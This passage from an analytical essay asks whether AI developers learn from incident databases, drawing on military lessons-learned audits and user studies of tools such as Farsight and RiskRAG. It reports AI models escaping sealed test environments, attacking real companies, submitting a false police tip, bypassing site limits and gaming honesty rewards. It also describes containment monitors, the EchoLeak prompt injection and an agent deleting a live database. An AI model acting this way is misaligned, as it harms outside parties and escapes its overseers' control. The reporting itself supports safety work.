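The department did act on the third cause, the laborious searching. At the time of the audit it was developing the Joint Lessons Learned Information System to connect the separate databases and let people search them with one easy tool. GAO welcomed this but warned that better software might not be enough without better guidance and reviews. It also recommended that the department involve other agencies in the design sooner. The department agreed to invite them but said it couldn't ensure that they would take part. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

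The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* (2008), an instruction to the participating organisations, made the new system the department's official one for joint lessons. Planners therefore no longer face the arrangement that GAO's auditors struggled with, and the 2007 findings shouldn't be taken to describe how they work today. But planners could still neglect the official system, and the instruction doesn't include the search records or new interviews needed to show that they use it.

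The programme's current web page, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program*, lists five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. None of them is a planner's own search for lessons before writing a plan. The stated aim is to improve the forces' doctrine, training, equipment and so on, which would bring lessons to planners indirectly. This is closer to the Army's approach to friendly fire than to McGregor's story of a risk officer who types a word into a search box before a launch.

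### How far the evidence reaches

None of the audits shows that plans were worse because planners hadn't consulted the lessons. In 2007 GAO didn't fully review the contingency plans, which were classified. Its findings on the use of lessons rest largely on what officials said, and it doesn't report how many of the 14 subordinate headquarters used the lessons. It concluded only that the department was at greater risk of repeating mistakes. A direct test would be to give similar planners the same task, provide relevant lessons to only some of them, and compare the results. Navy researchers have tried something like this in simulation.

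Planners may also have used lessons without opening a database. In 1995, officials at several Army schools told GAO that they used recorded lessons to develop training and update doctrine, but didn't track the resulting changes. An officer taught at one of these schools could have put a lesson into a plan years later without knowing where it came from, and an auditor who asked that officer about databases would have recorded no use. The audits therefore support the claim that planners and units often didn't consult the repositories directly, but not the broader claim that the military's repositories as a whole went unread.

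That claim is still a reason to doubt that developers will consult AI incident databases on their own initiative. Military planners had records written by colleagues, a manual that encouraged them to consult those records, and in the Army's case a large staff to help. An engineer at an AI company has a collection that outsiders compiled, mostly from news stories. Looking is much easier for her than it was for the planners, because she can search the AI Incident Database from her desk and it holds roughly 1,600 incidents, compared with the Army's 157,000 documents. But she has no more reason than they did to begin if her employer neither requires a search nor checks that she has done one.

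## The case that developers learn by other routes: their own incidents and private exchange

A third view is that incidents do change how developers test their models, but developers rarely learn of them from a public database. They learn of them from their own logs, user complaints, outside testers and one another. If so, it matters less that an engineer has little reason to search a database before a release, because many of the failures most relevant to her happened at her own company and she already knows about them.

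The companies' own publications support much of this view, describing several incidents that led to new tests or reviews, sometimes within days. These accounts need some caution, since companies have an interest in appearing to learn quickly. The best-documented case of one developer learning from another supports the view less well, because it began with a public announcement.

### Flattery and emotional reliance

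On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said one likely cause was that it had started rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the launch, some of the OpenAI staff who try out each new model by hand said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no release test for sycophancy, so it launched the update. On 2 May, a week after the release, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even without precise measurements.

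OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the incident, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but none of this work had become part of the release process. Staff would have learned little from a database entry about another company's sycophantic chatbot. The incident gave OpenAI a reason to act on a risk it had so far only studied.

A related change took much longer. On 27 October 2025, six months after it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI announced two additions to its baseline safety tests for future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists them as emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by then. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August version with a 3 October update. The share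 of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on the new mental-health test and from 51% to 98% on the emotional reliance test.

OpenAI picked difficult conversations for these tests, so the August scores don't mean that ChatGPT failed most distressed users. But running them before the August launch would have revealed a large weakness, which OpenAI evidently could fix.

It is less certain that the April incident led to the October tests. OpenAI did write in May that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI later admitted that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and said that their handling of long conversations needed improvement. By October the company had built a set of difficult long conversations based on real-world scenarios. This is close to what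 supporters of incident databases want developers to do, though OpenAI doesn't mention a database as the source.

Lawsuits over incidents may also prompt developers to add tests. OpenAI mentions no lawsuits in its May or October posts, so the posts don't connect the new tests to litigation. A company facing a lawsuit might prefer not to make that connection publicly.

### Escapes from test environments

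In 2026 the incidents became more serious. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out, and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI changed its training first. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good responses, on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments and extend the monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold. The pause may well have delayed a release, but OpenAI didn't give the original schedule. A delay would make this one of the few visible cases of an incident affecting a release date.

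According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company also tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. This is the regression test that McGregor recommends, and it depended on a recording that no news-based database would have. The result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch unfamiliar escapes, because OpenAI expanded it after studying this one.

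A less familiar escape soon followed, in September, and it showed that the company had improved at noticing escapes but not at ending them. A model in training exploited a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

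OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then built a central system, Control Room, which can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. These rules came four months after the Hugging Face disclosure and two months after the second escape.

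Developers can find such faults before an incident occurs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an exercise in which the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A past incident can suggest where to aim such an exercise, but the exercise can also reveal problems that no one has recorded.

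### One company's incident, another company's tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its own model, Claude, had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. According to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started reading transcripts on 23 July, saw worrying signs and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The whole review covered 141,006 test runs.

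In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and find hidden text. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment, had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

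This is unusually good evidence of influence. Anthropic had the transcripts for about three months without noticing the problem, then found it within three days of learning about a similar incident elsewhere. It says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Without OpenAI's announcement, the faulty tests could have continued for much longer.

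The changes went beyond closing the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow new practices. These include:

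- checking before each evaluation that the environment is sealed;
- having the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- making sure the task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target often looks for another one;
- telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

Anthropic also used OpenAI's incident to design new tests. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face escape. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated systems. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The company thanked OpenAI for publishing the details.

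Most of these measures make testing safer for the outside world but don't necessarily change what a model must pass before release. Anthropic points out that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. The new simulations come closer to changing how the models themselves are assessed, but Anthropic presents them as research and doesn't say it will base any release decision on them.

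The case supports part of the third view, since nobody at Anthropic had to search a database. But OpenAI had published the incident, so the case also supports the older argument that developers gain from open records of one another's failures. A database entry would probably have arrived too late to help Anthropic. It could still help a developer that starts running such tests two years from now, or one that missed a less famous incident.

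### Failures that only the company can see

Some incidents leave almost no trace outside the company. On 18 July 2026, during an exercise on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that handles live information. Journalists would have had nothing to report, so the AI Incident Database would have had no coverage to link to.

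Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks after Claude submitted it, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The report describes four kinds of behaviour, and the tip falls under submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did so within two weeks of finding the tip, but nearly three months after the tip was submitted.

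Training produces even less visible failures, and no outsider could have recorded the following ones at the time. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, staff discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and was collecting rewards for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic was also adding training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, found problems with over 10% of them, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

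These cases strongly support the third view. A company has transcripts, training records and the original software, while a public database has only what someone has already published. But companies can overlook their own evidence. Anthropic admits that its automated reviews, run after the fact, had generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts. By September it had searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents of models reaching the open internet, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

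### Outside testers and the Frontier Model Forum

Outside testers sometimes find failures that a developer has missed. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was separate from the mistake Anthropic had just found. Anthropic's new practices for testers followed 27 days later, and the company cites both sets of incidents as the reason for its wider changes.

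Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic ran its own evaluations on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's models. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could run the tests. Such testing can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident. However, the results came too late for these models' original releases, because customers could already use them.

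The main channel for private warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI lists itself, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the founders, in 2023. Member companies later signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories and gives three categories of information:

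1. vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI;
2. threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them;
3. capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The agreement is meant only to manage risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It would seem to cover an escape from a test environment, but probably not a coding agent that deletes a customer's files or a chatbot that flatters its users. It therefore covers only a small part of what the public databases collect, though possibly the part that worries frontier developers most.

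McGregor blames fear of lawsuits for companies' reluctance to publish their incidents, and a confidential warning to a competitor might carry less legal risk. A company could also privately describe a method of attack that would be dangerous to publish. It is unclear how well the agreement protects such warnings, because the Future of Life Institute gives no confidentiality terms and describes the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

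There is also no public evidence that a warning under the agreement changed a test. The Hugging Face escape would have been an obvious occasion for a warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed. But Anthropic dates its review to the public disclosure and doesn't mention a private message. Perhaps OpenAI had no time to send one, or Anthropic thought it improper to mention it. There is slightly more evidence that developers exchange information about ordinary security. OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it shares insights with other AI laboratories after real attacks, such as targeted phishing emails, but it doesn't say what those laboratories did with them.

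### What the companies say they consult

That transparency report also contains the most direct public answer to whether OpenAI uses other organisations' incident records. It follows a questionnaire from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, which began in February 2025. One question in the questionnaire is whether the company uses incident reports, "including reports shared by other organizations", to help identify risks. OpenAI answered only "yes". Anthropic gave the same one-word answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day.

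A company could honestly answer "yes" if its staff searched the AI Incident Database before every release, read the occasional news story or received warnings through the Forum. Both companies published their answers on 15 April 2025, ten days before OpenAI completed its sycophantic update. Any incident reports OpenAI was using at the time hadn't led it to test for sycophancy.

OpenAI has since given a fuller list of its sources in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. For assessing severe risks, the framework lists model tests, outside research, literature reviews, market analyses, experts, experience with other released models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI may also take advice from the Frontier Model Forum. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may then consider "other incidents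 affecting the industry". The framework doesn't mention incident databases.

The list fits the third view well because it names OpenAI's own experience and its contacts but not public databases. However, "external research and data" could easily include a database, and so could the unnamed sources behind the analysis of past cyberattacks in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

If such documents don't mention a database, that is only weak evidence that nobody used one. An engineer can get an idea from an incident record and write a test without telling the person who drafts the system card where the idea came from. Safety frameworks also cover a limited subject, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, describe them as plans for managing catastrophic risks. A team worried about biological weapons has little use for a database in which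 scams and impersonation are the largest recent group, so it might leave the database out even if colleagues working on everyday harms use it constantly. Lawyers might also object to a citation because it would prove that the company knew about a danger before it released the model.

A company could show whether incident databases influenced its decisions before a release by publishing which records its staff searched and what they changed as a result.

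### Each developer has to fail first

If developers learn mainly from their own failures, each one has to harm someone before it learns. Supporters of shared records can point to Anthropic's three incidents, which affected real organisations before anyone at the company knew to check for them. A new developer is worse off, because it has no past incidents to learn from and may have no access to private warnings. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that even xAI, a large developer, systematically shared incident data with others in the industry.

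Developers also learn from outside testers, attacks on their own systems and competitors' announcements, as people who hold the third view can point out, but the announcements have often come late. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour on 16 September 2026, and the earliest case was from October 2025. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says the company has acknowledged some incidents only after other people had reported them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also took months to report similar incidents.

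One of the delays may have mattered to Anthropic. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters later reported that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Anthropic's faulty evaluations had begun by April. If OpenAI had announced the takeover promptly, someone at Anthropic might have checked the transcripts in May instead of July. But the takeover was a lesser incident and might not have attracted enough attention to prompt a review.

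How much the objection matters depends on the harm. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, and most users were probably no worse off. Waiting for a first failure would be much harder to defend with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers already try to test for such risks in advance, without a past incident to work from, and learning about a near miss at another company would be especially valuable to them. Near misses are also the easiest events for a company to keep to itself. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no explicit standards for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Under its own new framework, staff report such cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

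## Why people use or ignore a repository

Military planners often didn't read their repositories, and AI developers might ignore incident databases too. If bad software put the planners off, better software should help, and the people who build AI databases can avoid the same mistakes. But it would make little difference if the planners didn't read the repositories because nobody expected them to.

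There is some evidence that both a repository's design and workplace conditions affect whether people use it. Good design can make a record easier to find and show it to someone at the right moment, but it can't do much about deadlines, fear of blame or managers who never ask about past incidents. Most of the research also measures how people think after reading about past failures, and their thinking is easier to change than their behavior.

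### Awareness and search cost

People can't use a database they don't know about, but raising awareness is fairly easy. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, studied a graduate course on AI and society at an American university. Most of the students got their news about AI from social media. After one 80-minute class exploring the database, most said they would use it occasionally or frequently. But awareness isn't enough, as GAO found with military planners.

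Searching can also be too much work. In *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems*, Weber, Aha and colleagues examined the Joint Universal Lessons Learned System around 2000. They describe it as still maintained, although GAO later wrote that support had ended in 1997. The system held 908 lessons, each with 43 fields. Its search engine didn't recognise synonyms or different forms of a word, so a planner who typed "evacuate" could miss a lesson about "evacuation". Planners also had to work out which repository to search, because there were more than a dozen other military repositories on the internet and more on classified networks.

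Weber and colleagues interviewed officers, civilian staff and contractors, and concluded that potential users saw most military repositories as useless. They don't say how many people they interviewed, and they had some interest in reaching a negative conclusion because they were proposing a replacement. But their conclusion agrees with what planners told GAO.

The AI Incident Database is much easier to search, but about a third of the students in the classroom study rated its ease of use as neutral, hard or very hard. The effort of searching is probably the obstacle that better software can reduce most. For example, a developer could have an AI agent do the searching.

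### Timing

A planner who knows about a repository and can search it still has to think of it at the right moment. For *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, Aha, Weber and colleagues talked to people at the Navy, the Department of Energy, NASA and elsewhere, and found that the intended users of stand-alone repositories didn't use them. One reason was that searching a repository was separate from the task they were doing, and nothing in their planning software reminded them that a useful lesson might exist.

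An organisation can write lessons into its standard procedures, so that people follow them without reading them. But some lessons are exceptions that don't fit into a general rule. The organisation can also email lessons to staff, but they then have to remember them when a relevant decision comes up, perhaps months later.

Aha and colleagues built software that monitors a planner's work and displays a lesson when the planner reaches a decision it applies to. One lesson was that an evacuation in a tropical climate needs a third more medical supplies than usual. The software would display this lesson while the planner was choosing supplies, and would change the plan if the planner accepted it.

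They tested the software in 2001 on simulated evacuations of civilians from a dangerous country. About 56 of the 5,120 lessons in a Navy repository were on such evacuations, and the researchers picked 11 that were clear and relevant. They then generated 100 random starting situations. For each one, a simulated planner produced one plan with the lessons and one without. A separate program ran each plan ten times to estimate its outcome, because chance affected the result.

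| Average result | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the operation | 39h50 | 32h48 |
| Time until evacuees received medical help | 29h37 | 24h13 |
| Casualties among evacuees | 11.48% | 8.69% |
| Casualties among friendly forces | 9.41% | 6.57% |
| Casualties among enemies | 3.08% | 3.14% |

In the simulation, operations were 18% shorter with the lessons, and evacuee casualties fell by 24%. But these results are weak evidence of whether real planners would benefit, because no people took part. A simulated planner has no deadline and no reason to distrust a lesson, so the test left out most of the reasons why people ignore repositories.

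The study also didn't test timing. The researchers compared plans made with lessons to plans made without them, because they found it difficult to simulate someone using an ordinary searchable database. The results could show that lessons improve plans, but not that presenting a lesson at the right moment works better than letting planners search for it.

Even the finding that lessons improve plans is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers used the available lessons to build the program that judged the plans, so a plan that followed the lessons was likely to score well. They also set up the situations so that the lessons would apply reasonably often.

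The statistical evidence is weak too. Aha and colleagues report significance tests only for the two durations, at p<0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. Their test statistics (1.60 and 1.39) meet that standard only on a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not whether lessons made plans worse. They were modest about what software could do, and wrote that organisational problems had to be addressed first.

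### Fit to the task

Farsight, a tool from Google researchers (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), applies the same idea to AI. It works inside the software that people use to write prompts (instructions to a language model) for a new application. Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight compares the prompt's meaning with that of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. A symbol shows how many reports are similar, and clicking it brings up the headlines of up to 30. Farsight also uses a language model to suggest who might use the application and how it could harm people.

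Farsight's users don't need to know about the database or search it, but they rated the list of incidents as less useful than the tool's other features. Some said the incidents weren't very relevant to their prompts, and others said the articles took time to read. For a maths tutor prompt, Farsight found articles about chatbots making things up, which some users considered too generic.

One problem with searching a repository is that similar wording doesn't mean a similar risk. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an email marketing tool. A search by text similarity returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The paper's system, also called RiskLens, also compares features such as the type of technology, the industry and the kind of output. It returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing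 emails, a misuse that a marketing company would want to know about.

Tang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to judge which method found the more relevant incident, and it chose RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also produced the ratings they used to train RiskLens, which may partly explain the result. But one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

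The 21 people who tried RiskLens, mostly graduate students and researchers, wanted to know which country's laws applied, who might be harmed and what safeguards were already in place, as well as whether two products were alike. One participant pointed out that an incident about missing consent might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. The same participant thought that researchers and developers would expect to learn "something we don't know" from a tool. That expectation would be hard to meet at a frontier laboratory, where staff probably already know the famous incidents.

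Organising the records by type of failure would help, but it takes so much work that an engineer preparing a release is unlikely to do it. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), researchers compared the concerns of developers who build on other companies' models with the failures in the AI Incident Database. To do this, two of them had to label all 874 incidents by hand, 100 at a time, settling their disagreements as they went.

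### Trust in the record

Developers who find a relevant record may still doubt it. Li and colleagues name reporting bias as a limitation of using public incidents as data, since reported failures aren't a representative sample of all failures. Editors also make judgements that others could dispute, and Paeth and colleagues expect new technologies to bring new ambiguities. Factual mistakes, such as the OECD monitor's apparent error about the Replit data, also give readers reason to doubt other entries.

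Slow reviews can also reduce trust in a repository. Nearly two weeks after their class, the students' reports to the AI Incident Database were still awaiting review. Some news links submitted by other people had waited one to two years, though items left in a queue may be harder to review than most. The students told Feffer and colleagues that faster reviews would make the database more credible.

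Links to the original sources seem to help. One RiskLens participant said that an early judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", but that the incident descriptions and sources made it possible to justify a rating. A developer can check an entry in the AI Incident Database the same way, though this takes longer.

### Time pressure, blame and managers' expectations

Weber and colleagues thought that decision-makers typically lacked the time, motivation and skill to use a repository. Better software can save time, but an engineer with a release next week may still prefer to spend ten free minutes on a bug she knows about. Searching the repository might turn up nothing, or a problem that would take another month to fix.

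Fear of blame might keep people from reading records as well as contributing to them. A team that has looked up a failure can't later claim it didn't know about the danger. Nobody seems to have measured how often this stops an AI developer from searching, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which some developers had reasons not to identify harms.

Fear of blame can also encourage people to search a repository. The RiskLens participant who had relied on gut feeling said the evidence made the decision feel "more defensible". Managers have a lot of influence over whether staff expect trouble for missing a known problem, which gives them a reason to consult the records, or for raising one, which gives them a reason to stay away.

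Managers also decide whether searching is part of anyone's job. While designing Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees about how they wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about potential harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One software engineer said they didn't use compliance tools such as checklists "unless I have to". Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the answers fit GAO's finding that nobody checked whether military planners had considered past lessons.

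A manager can encourage a team to use an incident database without any new software by asking before each release which past incidents the team looked at and what it did about them. If the database is already easy to search, this would probably increase its use more than another improvement to the search engine.

### Do people act differently after reading?

A study of Farsight provides the best evidence that a tool containing incident records can change how people think. Wang and colleagues divided 42 Google employees into three groups of 14. Everyone first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Each group then considered a classifier for toxic comments, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide to finding harms. Finally, everyone listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

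On average, the Farsight group named 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and the group with the simpler version named 3.00 more. The group with the written guide named 0.14 fewer. The effect sizes for the two versions of Farsight were d = 1.21 and 1.27, which are normally considered very large. But seven reviewers rated the extra harms, on average, no more likely or severe than the ones people had thought of before. These ratings may be unreliable, because the reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

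The longer lists can't be attributed to the incident records alone, because both versions of Farsight also displayed harms that a language model had generated. The researchers ran the final task immediately after the training and measured how many harms participants could think of. They didn't follow participants back to their own projects or measure whether anyone changed an application.

Feffer and colleagues surveyed students' attitudes before and after the class, and 30 of the 36 participants completed both surveys. Two-thirds said the database had made them more motivated to take the course. After the class, more of them put safety or accountability first among the values AI developers should promote, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. The study had no comparison group, and the students' discussions of incidents with one another might also have changed their minds. Most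 still thought engineers had a crucial role in preventing harm, but the database hadn't given them a clearer idea of what engineers should do.

An experiment outside AI came closer to measuring behaviour. In *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (Anandayuvaraj, Thulluri and colleagues, 2022), 21 computer engineering students made eight design choices for a warehouse run by robots, such as whether to buy one collision sensor for $10,000 or two for $20,000. Seven students had no help. Eight read two guidelines, one of which was to provide backups for critical systems. The other six read the guidelines along with the failures behind them, including two plane crashes that began with faulty data from a single sensor.

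The students who had read about the failures mentioned safety more often when explaining their choices, but all three groups made similar choices. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and students answering a questionnaire may not behave like engineers at work. Still, the result is a reason not to treat better explanations as proof of better decisions.

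The failure stories may also have made some students too cautious. Students who read them misjudged which parts of the warehouse were critical more often than those who read only the guidelines. The researchers had added a budget because participants in an early trial without one picked the safest option every time. Real developers also have to decide which precautions are worth paying for, and a frightening story may not help them decide.

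In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) measured hypothetical choices between AI models. Their tool, also called RiskRAG, drafts a report on a model's risks, using the documentation of similar models and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for a task such as transcribing speech for subtitles. They then read about a related past incident and a risk report, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections of the model's ordinary documentation.

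Among the developers, 82% changed their choice after reading RiskRAG's report and 76% did after reading the ordinary documentation, a difference of about two people. The figures for designers were 70% and 62%. Three of the researchers independently scored the explanations people gave for their choices, and rated them better with RiskRAG in both groups.

Many people switched models in both conditions. Reading about a past incident may have made them reconsider, but everyone read about one in both conditions, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the other information. Participants also gave up little by switching, because the researchers had deliberately chosen models of similar quality. A developer who has spent months on a model would find it much harder to abandon.

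The evidence from RiskLens is weaker on this point. Its users rated their plans for assessing risks higher on all 11 measures after trying the tool, but they were rating their own work at the end of a single session, and there was no control group.

None of these studies followed a product to its release. A company could get stronger evidence by showing past incidents to a random half of its teams and counting the tests and safeguards that each half added. It would also need to check whether the additions were useful, since a team can easily add a pointless test to show that it has read the incidents.

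### A worked example

A record has to clear several hurdles before it influences a release, so even fairly good chances at each one can produce a small total. Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model. The following figures are invented:

- the chance that a relevant record exists is 0.5;
- the chance that someone searches is 0.6;
- the chance that a searcher finds the record, if it exists, is 0.5;
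- the chance that the record, once found, changes a test is 0.3.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the database would change a test in about one release in 22, even though someone searches it before most releases.

If the company makes searching compulsory and everyone complies, the second figure rises to 1 and the total to 7.5%. If it instead improves the search software so that people find 90% of the relevant records, the total rises to 8.1%. Doing both raises it to 13.5%. With these figures, neither change is clearly better than the other, and a company would do best to make both.

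The calculation assumes that a rule changes only how often people search. But people who search because they have to may be less careful than people who want an answer. If compulsory searching cut the chance of finding a record from 0.5 to 0.3, the total would fall back to 4.5%, the same as without the rule. People can also learn to ignore software that displays records automatically. Wang and colleagues compare this to hospital staff ignoring alarms when most alarms require no action.

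Even if everyone searched and found every relevant record, a record would change a test in only 15% of cases. Half of the cases would have no relevant record, and most of the records found in the other half wouldn't change a test. To raise that share, the database would need to cover more of the failures that developers face, or developers would need stronger reasons to act on what they read.

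## Whether AI incident records contain what a frontier developer needs

The worked example assumed that half of all releases have a relevant record and that three in ten of the records people find would change a test. Both figures depend on what the records contain.

Public records of some failures are detailed enough to build a test from. Recent entries on coding agents often give the model, the task and the command that did the damage. But many other entries describe scams in which nobody has identified the AI system, and the databases have little on the risks that worry frontier developers most, such as help with biological weapons.

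### What a test designer needs

To turn an incident into a test for a new model, an engineer would ideally know which model and version failed, what instructions it had, what tools it could use, what happened and in what order, why it happened, and what fixed it.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the information needed to analyze an incident into three groups. Activity logs contain the prompts, the files or web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation gives the system's exact version, its settings and any recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what access the agent had. They found that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor didn't collect these items, because both relied on news articles and other public information.

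Even an official notice can leave out the cause of an incident. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices didn't explain why the model followed the instructions. Copilot may have mistaken them for the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the model's reasoning and the logs to determine which happened.

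An engineer testing a different model needs less detail from an incident record, because she has to recreate the situation, not explain the original failure. She can hide an instruction in an email, ask her own model to summarise the inbox, and see whether it follows the instruction. The original model's settings hardly matter for this test. The cause becomes important if her model also fails and she has to decide what to change.

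### Two entries compared

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* is one of the more informative entries. In July 2026 a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate made-up data for testing a program on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then, to clean up, used a command that empties the table of users and every table that depends on it. The address given for the test database was the live database's address, so the agent erased real data.

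Incident 982 in the AI Incident Database is much less useful to a test designer. It covers a March 2025 scam in which people used deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to pose as executives in Singapore. The entry has one press report and identifies the technology's makers only as "deepfake technology developers".

| What a test designer needs | GPT-5.6 Sol deletion | Singapore scam |
|---|---|---|
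| Model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unidentified |
| Instructions | The task, but not its exact wording | Unknown, since the tool is unidentified |
| Tools | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with access to a live database | Zoom and WhatsApp, as the scammers' channels |
| Sequence of events | Tests, then clean-up, then deletion | The scam, but not how anyone made the deepfakes |
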